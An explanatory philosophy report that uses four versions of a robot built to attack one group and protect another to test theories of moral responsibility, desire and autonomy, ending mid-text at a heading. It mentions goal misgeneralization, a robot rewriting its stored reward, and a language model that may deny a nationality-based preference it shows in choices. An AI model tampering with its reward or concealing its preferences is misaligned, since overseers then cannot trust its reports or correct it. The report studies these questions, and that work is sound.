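# Could a robot designed to want to fight be morally responsible for what it does?

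## The fighting robot and the meaning of moral responsibility

An agent is morally responsible for an action if the agent can deserve blame or praise for it. Most adults are morally responsible for much of what they do, but small children and animals are usually thought not to be. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine ever could be. A robot designed to want to fight is a good test case because its designer gave it the desire its victims would blame it for.

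Suppose a designer builds a robot that wants to attack members of one group of people, group A, and protect members of another, group B. An unarmed man from group A is crossing a square, threatening nobody, when the robot breaks his arm. Later, somebody throws a brick at a woman from group B. The robot steps in front of the brick, and she is unhurt.

Robots that work very differently inside could fit this description, and the differences matter to almost every argument about the case. The four versions below were invented for this report as illustrations.

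- Version 1 follows fixed targeting rules. If its camera picks out a member of group A within reach, it strikes; if something is about to hit a member of group B, it moves in between. Nothing that happens to it changes the rules.
- Version 2 learns. Its designer gave it a built-in reward, a number that rises when a member of group A comes to harm and when a member of group B escapes it, and the robot repeats whatever has pushed the number up. It found out by trial how to approach a man without alarming him. It had no say in what the number rewards.
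- Version 3 can also reflect on its wish to fight. It compares the wish with other things it might care about and endorses it, so it has a higher-order desire, a desire about its own desires: it wants to want to fight. But the wish is an unsheddable value, one that its holder's psychology gives it no way to get rid of or greatly weaken. Had Version 3 come to hate the wish, the wish would have stayed.
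- Version 4 reflects in the same way and can give the wish up. On the afternoon in the square it has not done so.

All four versions make the same movements and cause the same injury. Whether the simpler ones can be said to "want" anything depends on what a desire is, which is disputed. Versions 3 and 4 assume, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reflect on its wishes. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä describe a human case that resembles Version 4. A soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values and kills for a living as a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They observe that nobody finds this implausible in a man, and ask whether it would even be imaginable in a robot. Version 4 assumes that it would be. Version 3 resembles a son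 who thinks just as hard about killing and decides that he approves, but who could not have stopped wanting to kill if he had decided otherwise.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has several senses, and much confusion about machines comes from sliding between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which is reproduced in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. After getting drunk every night, he was also responsible, in another sense, for the loss of the ship. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) separates causal, legal, role and moral responsibility, and gives the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest caused the breakage, but a host who comes in from the kitchen and asks who is responsible usually also wants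 to know whose fault it was and perhaps who should pay.

In every version of the case in the square, the robot causes the broken arm. The designer and whoever charged the battery also cause it, earlier in the chain of events. Causal responsibility requires very little, so things like the weather can have it too.

Legal liability concerns what a court may impose. A court might order the robot's manufacturer to pay for the man's treatment without finding that anyone there had behaved badly. The order would not determine who, if anyone, deserves blame.

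"Responsibility" can also mean a duty, often one that comes with a role, as a parent has a responsibility to care for a child. The designer has a duty not to let a dangerous machine loose, and a guard on the square may have a duty to stop it. Someone can have a duty to prevent an attack he did nothing to cause, and if he neglects it, he may become blameworthy too. This is one way these relations affect each other, as Tognazzini notes.

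None of this is enough for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing something from being to blame for it with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but his ignorance may clear him of blame. A young child can also cause an outcome without being the sort of agent anyone should blame for anything.

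Some philosophers have tried to explain moral responsibility without appealing to desert. In 1930, Moritz Schlick argued that the person responsible is simply the one whose conduct punishment or reward would change. By that test Version 2 is a fairly good candidate, since anyone able to lower its reward after each attack could teach it to attack less. R. Jay Wallace objects to such views that blame is a backward-looking attitude towards an individual who has done wrong, and that techniques for steering behaviour involve no such attitude. His objection has force for the robot, because engineers retrain machines every day and can do so without supposing that the machines deserve anything, which leaves the hard question of whether the robot could deserve blame.

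The anger of the people in the square does not answer that question either. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon explain that theorists disagree about which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. On one view, an agent's capacities determine whether it is responsible, and resentment is at best a fairly good guide to that. On the other, which descends from P. F. Strawson, responsibility consists in attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The second view seems to imply that if most people started blaming toddlers, toddlers would be blameworthy. Its defenders usually avoid this by adding that the resentment must also be fitting, meaning that there must be the right sort of reason for feeling it. With that addition, the crowd's anger does not prove on either view that the robot is responsible.

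### An act that expresses the agent, and an act it must answer for

Gary Watson's 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" further divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses who the agent is and where the agent stands on questions of value. An agent is accountable for an action when others may fairly impose sanctions for it, as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*.

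Watson's example was a vicious criminal who had been abused as a child. The man's cruelty is really his own and shows what he stands for, and Watson called him "malicious and cruel in a sense that no nonreflective being could be". Yet people also tend to pity him, because they think he has suffered too much already and that almost anyone might have come out of that childhood morally ruined. Watson explains the two reactions by distinguishing attributability from accountability. The crime is attributable to the man, so it is right to judge him cruel. Whether he is accountable also depends on whether it is fair to demand better of him and to turn on him when he fails, and his history may bear on that. Holding someone to account in this sense involves condemnation, unlike switching off a robot or locking a man up purely to keep others safe.

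An attack by Version 3 can prompt the same two reactions. The robot has considered its wish to fight and approves of it, so someone might say that the broken arm shows what Version 3 stands for. They could still think punishment unfair, because the robot could never have rid itself of the wish. With Version 1, even the first reaction is in doubt, because having a list of targeting rules may not amount to standing for anything.

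Not everyone accepts that the two faces of responsibility can be separated. Philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, whom others call attributionists, hold that an action's reflecting the agent's own judgements about what matters is enough for blame, even if the agent had a terrible upbringing. If they are right, Version 3 would be blameworthy as long as its attack expresses its values, whereas on Watson's view we would still have to ask whether blaming it is fair.

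### Control and knowledge

Two conditions recur in nearly every account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient: the agent must have had enough control over the action, and must have been in a suitable state of knowledge about it. The pairing goes back to Aristotle. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds it again at the centre of Hart's work, as a capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Nobody is to blame for a muscle spasm, and nobody is to blame for harm that comes of blameless ignorance. (A minority of philosophers fold the knowledge condition into control, or deny that it is a separate condition.)

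A power surge that jerked the robot's arm into a passer-by would be like the spasm, and punching through a door with no way of knowing that someone stood behind it would be like the ignorance. Neither happened in the square. The robot hit the man it was aiming at and accurately predicted what the blow would do to his arm. So even Version 1 passes both tests on a minimal reading of them.

Few theorists would stop at the thin reading. The knowledge required for responsibility may include some grasp that hurting a harmless man is wrong, as well as the ability to predict physical injury. Some philosophers take control to be the ability to have done otherwise, while others take it to be the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Being unable to lose a wish is also different from being unable to resist it on a particular occasion; a person who can never shake off a fear of heights may still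 climb a ladder. We are told only that Version 3 cannot lose its wish to fight, not whether it could have held back in the square.

### Excuses and exemptions

When someone fails one of these conditions, the failure may concern a single act or the whole agent. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson sorted the things people say on behalf of those who have hurt others into two groups. Those in the first group, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative", are reasons to see the injury as one for which the agent was not fully responsible, without questioning the agent's standing. Those in the second, such as "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted", are reasons to see the agent as someone from whom it makes no sense to demand ordinary goodwill. Philosophers still use Watson's later names for the two groups, excuses and exemptions.

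Strawson also wrote that when an exemption holds, resentment gives way to what he called the objective attitude, in which people come to see the agent as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. He remarked that one can fight such an agent but cannot quarrel with it.

Someone who defended the robot by pointing to the power surge would be offering an excuse, which would not rule out blaming it on other occasions. Someone who said "it's only a machine" would be claiming an exemption, which would cover the robot's shielding of the woman as well as its attack on the man. Most people would say "it was built that way", which is harder to classify. This plea more closely resembles Strawson's example of the systematically perverted mind, which is an exemption, although it sounds like the excuse "he couldn't help it". Even if the plea exempts Version 1, that doesn't mean it exempts Version 4, which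 was also built that way but could have changed.

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers mean different things when they call an agent autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that in robotics, an autonomous system can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an outside operator. Philosophers mean self-government, or living by one's own values. Hakli and Mäkelä quote Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then either identify with them or change them.

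If Version 2 patrolled for a week with nobody at the controls, finding its own routes, coping with unfamiliar streets and improving its tactics, an engineer would call it highly autonomous. By the philosopher's standard it is not autonomous at all, because it does not and cannot consider whether harming members of group A is worth doing. Oimann and Tollon report that Heather Roff draws the same distinction for autonomous weapons, between machine autonomy and moral autonomy. A report that a robot acted "autonomously" is therefore no evidence that it was morally responsible. Dworkin's wording makes Version 3 hard to classify, since Version 3 identifies with its wish but cannot change it.

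### Determinism

One objection, which would apply to every version, is that the robot's construction and circumstances made it do whatever it did. This resembles a much older worry about people. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single possible future. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything. Peter van Inwagen's argument is that under determinism our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before our birth, and since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists hold that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. The compatibilist Schlick argued that the opposite of freedom is compulsion, as when someone is locked up or threatened with a gun, and that an action can have causes without anyone being compelled to do it.

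Harry Frankfurt gave compatibilists another argument in 1969. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black is secretly ready to interfere with his thinking and make him do it if he wavers. Jones does it without wavering, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics answer with a dilemma about how Black can know what Jones will do. If Jones's decision already has a determining cause, incompatibilists will deny that he is responsible. If it has none, he may have had an alternative after all.

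If determinism is true, it applies to the designer and the man with the shopping as much as to the robot, so it cannot by itself show that the robot is less responsible than they are. Adding genuine randomness to the robot's controls would not obviously help, because an attack that happened by chance looks like bad luck. Libertarians, the incompatibilists who think that people are responsible because determinism is false, face the same difficulty. Other incompatibilists are sceptics, who conclude that nobody is morally responsible whether or not determinism is true.

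Anything that could set the robot apart from people must lie in more particular facts about it, and the questions about those facts depend on one another. Does the robot want to fight, or do its rules and rewards merely make it move? If it does want to, can a wish that somebody else installed be its own? Does it matter that a designer installed the wish for a purpose, given that genes and upbringing also leave people with wishes they never chose? Can the robot recognise that the man's harmlessness is a reason not to strike him, and act on that reason? Are the answers the same for the woman it shielded as for the man it hurt? How much of the blame belongs to the designer, or to whoever sent the robot into the square? Could there be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to be fairly responsible? And if the robot did deserve blame, what would blaming or punishing it involve?

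## Whether a programmed goal is a genuine want

People sometimes say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but nobody resents the thermostat when the room gets stuffy. If the fighting robot wanted to hurt the man in the square only in this sense, resenting it would be hard to justify. Philosophers disagree about what more a genuine want requires, so whether the robot has one depends on the theory and on the version of the robot.

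### Theories of desire

On the standard view, a desire is a disposition to act. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) give a simple version of this view in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, on which an agent wants something if it tends to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. They apply this to an imaginary driverless taxi that aims to maximise profit, and they also imagine a combat drone whose only desire in combat is to kill people. They treat both desires as intrinsic, meaning that neither depends on a more basic desire.

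Suppose the man from group A steps behind a parked van. Version 2 looks for a way round the van, because it has learned to pursue a result in different ways. Version 1 stands still, because its rule covers only people within reach. Version 1 is disposed to make a certain movement under a certain condition, which is much less than being disposed to cause harm by whatever means will work. So on this view Versions 2 and 3 want to fight and Version 1 hardly does.

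Someone might object that real beliefs also affect what their holder says, so Version 2 has no beliefs and therefore lacks the right kind of dispositions. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this would imply that infants, most animals and adults with severe aphasia don't want anything, when they plainly do.

Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's claim that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List expects many readers to think this makes agency depend on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent.

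Once we know Version 1's rules, assuming that it wants to hurt people doesn't help us predict what it will do. The assumption helps a lot with Version 2, whose behaviour depends on a great many learned adjustments that nobody can easily read. If we assume that it wants to hurt members of group A and has noticed that they run when they see it coming, we can predict that it will approach from behind.

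Fred Dretske set a stricter test than successful prediction. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an inner state is a reason for what an agent does only if the state's meaning helps explain why it controls the agent's movements, and that this comes about through the individual's own learning. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, the result changes its brain so that the sight of the lever leads it to press. The rat's own past explains this connection, whereas its ancestors' past explains an inborn reflex and an engineer's knowledge explains a preset rule in a machine. By this test, Version 1 has no reasons of its own for striking. Version 2 does, because it approaches people quietly as a result of what quiet approaches led to before. It can have these reasons without having chosen its reward, just as a rat can without having chosen to like food.

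Other philosophers who explain desires by their functions, such as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, are more open to machines having desires. Altehenger and colleagues report that most philosophers in this camp would accept that deliberate design can give a state its function, as evolution can. Otherwise they would have to deny desires to an android that behaved and processed information exactly as a person does. If they are right, Version 1's rule is not ruled out as a desire because a designer wrote it. The only problem is that the rule is so rigid.

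According to Timothy Schroeder's reward theory, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, what someone wants depends on how their learning system works. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate this with two dancers. Ella moves her left foot forward, Louis moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes a positive learning signal more likely in Louis's brain. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and responding with his, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On the reward theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system treats the representation of a smile in this way. His behavior is evidence of the want but doesn't constitute it. On this theory, Version 1 has no intrinsic desires because it has no learning signal. Version 2 has one, and what it wants depends on which representations trigger it.

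Other theories hold that wanting requires feeling. On a simple version, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one comes to believe it has happened. Galen Strawson supported a view of this kind by describing the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who cannot act but have strong hopes about the weather. If such creatures are possible, wanting does not require a disposition to act.

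A rising number in Version 2's memory is not obviously a pleasure. But Altehenger and colleagues argue that nobody can yet rule out that a machine has feelings, because even those who think feelings depend on physical or functional properties disagree about which ones. Whether responsibility requires consciousness is a separate question.

Finally, some philosophers hold that to want something is to see it as good, or as something there is reason to do. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in radios being on. Quinn thought this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, and many people hesitate to call it a desire. Version 1 is very like this man, while Version 3 approves of fighting and so sees it as good. Version 2 is in between because it makes no judgements about value,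 but some defenders of the view require only that the thing wanted appears good, as a straight stick in water appears bent even to someone who knows it is straight. A reward signal might be a crude form of such an appearance.

| Theory | Version 1 (fixed rules) | Version 2 (learns from reward) | Version 3 (reflects and approves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act on beliefs | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
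| Intentional stance | Only as a thermostat does | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske: role gained by learning | No | Yes | Yes, if it learned as Version 2 did |
| Reward theory | No | Yes | Yes, if it has Version 2's reward system |
| Feeling | No sign of it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seeing as good | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Version 4 would get the same verdicts as Version 3, because being able to give up a want doesn't affect whether one has it now.

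The case that Version 1 wants to fight is weak on every theory, so the real disagreement is about Version 2. Anyone who argues that Version 2 lacks this want because it makes no judgements about what is good will have trouble explaining how a rat can want food. The feeling theories avoid that problem, since rats presumably feel hunger, so they give the sceptic a better argument. But that argument depends on Version 2 lacking the relevant feelings, and nobody knows how to check whether it does.

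### Are the goals borrowed?

Someone could accept all this and still object that Version 2's goal belongs to its designer. Spiegel (2024) notes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that, on the usual engineering definition, an artificial agent has no goals of its own because people define its goals from outside.

John Searle made the best-known argument for this. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody who wanted milk wrote it, so philosophers call its meaning derived. The shopper's own thought about milk has original meaning, since it is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it that way. In a 1980 passage reproduced in Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Searle wrote that the meaning we seem to find in a computer's states exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. He accepted that some machines can think, since he took human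 beings to be machines, but he denied that running the right program could ever be enough. If he was right, the robot's state of "wanting to harm group A" has only derived meaning, like an item on the designer's shopping list.

Philosophers are still having a similar dispute about chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that a chatbot cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new machine-made text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, but they see a difficulty when a chatbot invents a name for a new thing. No human writer had that thing in mind, so it is unclear whose meaning the name could inherit. Version 2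 raises the same difficulty if it discovers that members of group A gather at a certain tram stop at dawn and begins to wait there, because its designer never had a plan about the tram stop for it to borrow.

Dennett answered Searle in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a hibernation capsule until then. You can't rely on anyone to power and protect the capsule for centuries, so you put it inside a robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. Because you can't predict what will happen and will be asleep, the robot has to work out for itself what to do. It may also have to compete for supplies with robots other people have built for the same purpose, and decide which of them to cooperate with. It will form goals that never occurred to you. It might stop caring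 for you, perhaps because another robot has talked it into a different project.

By Searle's standard, all this robot's goals would be derived from yours. Dennett then compared the robot with us, using Richard Dawkins's picture of living things as survival machines for genes. In that picture, natural selection produced our bodies and brains because they kept genes going, much as you built the robot to keep yourself going. If our goals are real despite that origin, the robot's goals can be real even though they come from your purposes.

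The natural reply is that genes have no purposes and natural selection has no thoughts, so people could not have borrowed their meanings from either. This is true, and it is a real difference between people and the survival robot. But if a process with no mind in it can produce creatures with goals of their own, it is hard to see why putting a mind at the start would prevent this. Searle's defenders need some other reason to deny that the robot has goals. Searle's was that brains have causal powers that no program has just by being a program. This objection concerns how the robot works, and it would apply equally to a program that nobody had written. It therefore doesn't support the idea that the robot's goals are unreal because they came from a designer.

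Dennett's story removes a general objection to machine goals but does not show that any particular machine has them. This limitation matters more for the robot in the square than the previous one. The survival robot is convincing because it is so flexible. A capsule with a timer and a smoke alarm would also be there to keep you alive, but nobody would be tempted to say it wanted you to live. Version 1 is like the capsule, while Version 2 is like the survival robot. If Version 2's designer died the day after switching it on, it would keep finding new ways to hurt members of group A, including some the designer would never have thought of.

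This leaves open whether Version 2's want is its own in the sense that matters for autonomy. That depends on how the want fits with whatever else the robot values.

### Why a reward is not yet a want

We can't infer what Version 2 wants from its reward alone. The reward is a number that goes up when a member of group A comes to harm, but it doesn't follow that the robot wants either the harm or a higher number. When a high number follows an action during training, the learning procedure strengthens the connections that produced the action. Those connections might involve a representation of harm, a representation of the number, or neither.

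Suppose that every member of group A wore a red armband during training. Attacking armbands would have earned the same reward as attacking members of group A, so the training could not have favoured one over the other. We would find out which the robot had learned only when it met a member of group A without an armband, or something else with one. Langosco and colleagues reported a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a video game by rewarding it for getting a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to run to the right.

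If Version 2 wanted the number itself, it should be interested in any way of raising it, such as opening its own casing and rewriting the memory where the number is stored. But it may have no such interest, because if it never discovered this method in training, nothing strengthened a tendency to use it.

The reward theory of desire preserves this distinction. It holds that wanting is a matter of reward, but the reward it describes belongs to a learning system inside the agent that responds to the agent's own representations. Version 2 carries its reward system with it and keeps learning on the street, so the theory applies to it. Chatbots are usually different, because a separate program called a reward model often scores their answers during training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues warn in *Utility Engineering* (2025) against confusing this model with the chatbot's own values.

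If engineers trained a robot with an outside reward and then stopped it from learning, the reward theory implies that it would have no intrinsic desires, however persistently it chased people across the square. On the disposition view, it would still want to hurt them as much as ever. Many people will count this against the reward theory, since victims could not tell this robot from one that still learned from reward.

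### Fighting for its own sake or to protect group B

The robot might attack group A to protect group B. Philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake a final want, and a desire for something as a means to something else an instrumental want. A robot that fights only because it thinks fighting keeps group B safe wants to fight in a weaker sense than one that would fight anyway.

One way to test whether the robot wants fighting for its own sake is to give it a peaceful way to protect group B, such as locking a gate that keeps everyone in the group safe and hurts nobody. If it fights only to protect group B, it should lock the gate once it understands what the gate does, and ignore the man crossing the square. If it wants fighting for its own sake, it may well lock the gate and hit him anyway.

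A single trial would prove little. The robot might keep fighting for group B's sake because it doesn't trust the gate. It might choose the gate because locking it uses less battery than fighting. Version 2 might also keep attacking out of habit, having practised attacking a great deal before it ever saw a gate. An experimenter would have to let it practise with the gate until its choices settled down, and make locking the gate take as much effort as a fight. Then the experimenter could try cases in which attacking would not protect group B. If a man from group A is stranded on an island and can't reach anyone, a robot that swims out to hit him is not doing it for group B. If the robot attacks even when doing so puts people in group B in danger, it cares more about the fight than about them.

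The attack in the square is some evidence that the fighting is not just a means, because the man was unarmed and threatening nobody. But the robot could have wrongly expected him to become a threat later. The designer made Version 2's reward rise both when group A is harmed and when group B is safe, so the reward theory suggests that it has two final wants. But it might have learned to want something else in training, as the armbands show.

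Version 3 could tell us why it fights, but we would still need to watch what it did, because it might be wrong about itself, or might lock the gate only because it had noticed the experimenter. Examining its inner workings would not be a reliable substitute either. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that try to find beliefs and desires inside language models are too fragile by themselves and need a grounding in behaviour.

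### Experiments on language models

The most extensive experiments on what existing machines prefer use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text. These models have no bodies, and their makers did not design them to want to fight. But the experiments are useful here because they show how much a pattern of choices can differ from a want.

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them pick one of each pair. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers measuring how much a model prefers each outcome, that would predict its choices. In their method each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability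 that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two averages, measured against how much the utilities vary, and $\Phi$ (the normal distribution function) turns that gap into a probability. If a model's choices were haphazard, no set of utilities would predict them well. For larger models the predictions got better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went round in a circle, with the model preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

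The researchers also looked for instrumental preferences by writing 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. For example, one start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and the other 20%. The larger models' utilities for the starting situations came closer to what the chances of each ending would justify. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

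Some of the preferences resembled the fighting robot's partiality. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices implying that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think this is overstated. Someone who prefers a seaside holiday to a new bicycle should still prefer the holiday if it gets better. To test models for this kind of coherence, they took outcomes from the earlier list and wrote seven versions of each, ranked from least to most worth choosing. After checks, they kept 100 of these sets and had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version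 of an outcome less often than a worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. Bigger models were not reliably more coherent. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Turning reasoning on raised their scores to 58.6% and 74.3%.

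The test is strict because a single small dip fails the whole sequence, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. But a model also passes if its choices don't change at all from one step to the next, which makes the test lenient too. Ajayi and colleagues note that the average curves for Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the highest score, were notably flat. So the result counts against the models having a neat, fixed ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't show that they have no preferences.

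Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences move a model to act. They first measured the preferences of seven models and found them coherent, because the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese into English. Each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which version of the prompt each entry came from.

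The prospect of a preferred outcome made no clear difference. Excluding ties, entries written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models could have done better. When the researchers simply told them how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that encouragement.

The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously, as a person might not in a game of make-believe, but they did respond to what the money was for. When it would go to a harmful cause of a kind their makers had probably trained them to avoid, their work got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, though the effects on how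 well they did tasks were mixed or absent.

On the disposition view, this is a serious problem for the claim that the models want the outcomes they choose. A want should show up in whatever an agent can do to get what it wants, but these preferences show up mainly when someone asks for a choice or something close to one. In that respect, the models are like Version 1 when the man steps behind the van. A fighting robot that reliably chose "a member of group A comes to harm" on a questionnaire but did nothing to bring it about would not want to fight in the sense that worries people.

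The evidence also fits something less stable than a want. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes that a model's values are a range of tendencies that shift with the context and with how the model reasons, and that nothing in the model corresponds to a fixed personality. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world by the standards of several theories of representation, but leave open whether they have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

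It is not even clear what a chatbot's wants would belong to. One model can hold many conversations at once, and Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states would belong to a running copy of the model, a single conversation or something else. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also taken up this question. It is easier to say what the fighting robot's wants would belong to, because it has one body and one continuous history of learning. The machine that learned to approach people quietly is the same one that broke the man's arm.

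## Whether a built-in want can be the robot's own

Even if the robot does want to fight, blaming it may seem unfair because the want came from its designer. People sometimes have wants that they don't see as their own. A man who feels driven to wash his hands forty times a day wants to wash them, but he may think of the want as something that happens to him. Structural accounts explain this by how the want fits with the rest of his mind now. Historical accounts also consider how he came to have it.

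### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known structural account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act, and he thinks persons differ from other creatures because they care what their will is. Having a desire about a desire isn't enough for this. He imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want it to move him to take the drug. If the doctor did want the craving to move him, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A creature with no second-order volitions is a "wanton". It may be very clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

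Frankfurt compares several addicts who all give in to the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it and loses. Because he sides with his desire to abstain, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if he lost it. He would take the drug whether or not he approved of his craving, so Frankfurt doesn't think his will is free. But he also wants the craving to move him, so Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" (quoted in Pomona College course notes). Frankfurt thinks acting in this way is enough for moral responsibility.

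Version 2 is a wanton. It works out how to get close to a man without alarming him, but it never considers whether it wants to be a robot that does this. Version 3 is like the willing addict. It could not have lost the wish to fight, and it wants that wish to be what moves it to act. If a loose wire made it gentle, it would ask someone to fix the wire. So on Frankfurt's account, Version 3 breaks the man's arm of its own free will.

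Watson raised a difficulty for this account in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is only another desire, so introducing one into a conflict adds a competitor without explaining why any of the desires is especially the agent's own. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires and not care which of them wins. Frankfurt had anticipated this, and held that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. Watson thought this stopped the series arbitrarily. If commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the higher levels would be unnecessary.

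Watson's own account distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in what they want. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Those values, together with beliefs about the facts, lead to judgements about what to do, and people act freely when those judgements determine what they do. Watson thought a kleptomaniac's thefts seem unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of his values, not because of determinism.

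Version 3 values fighting if its endorsement is a judgement of this kind. But Watson also noticed that a desire can make someone think a thing worthwhile only while he wants it. We would therefore have to ask Version 3 about fighting when it was calm, for example when no member of group A was nearby. If it still defended its attacks, it would probably value fighting. If it approved of fighting only with a target in view, its approval might only be an effect of the desire.

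On this account, some attitudes that remain from a person's upbringing are also not his own. A man whose parents taught him that divorce is always wrong may still be averse to it after he has concluded that nothing justifies staying married. Watson denies that the aversion is one of the man's values, because the man no longer agrees with it. That reason does not apply to Version 3, which agrees with its wish to fight.

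### Installing the approval as well

A designer who can install a wish to fight can presumably also install approval of that wish. Watson made this objection in his introduction to the 1982 collection. He thought Frankfurt had explained what is wrong with compulsive desires but not with indoctrination, since the contented citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He concedes in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem. If Version 3's designer fixed in advance what it would conclude about fighting, its reflection on the matter is less impressive.

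Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a 2002 passage that Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, he wrote that manipulators might succeed in giving someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be morally responsible for acting on it. He reasoned that circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether these are natural forces or other people's plans. Cyr agrees, and adds that being programmed would not make a machine with the right psychological structure any less free.

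Frankfurt also required someone's desires to be fairly well integrated with the rest of their mind, a condition Alfred Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025). If a robot cared about people's safety and an engineer added a wish to fight, that wish might clash with everything else in its mind and fail this test. Version 3 passes, at least if the other things it cares about fit with fighting as well as it thinks they do.

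### Ann and Beth

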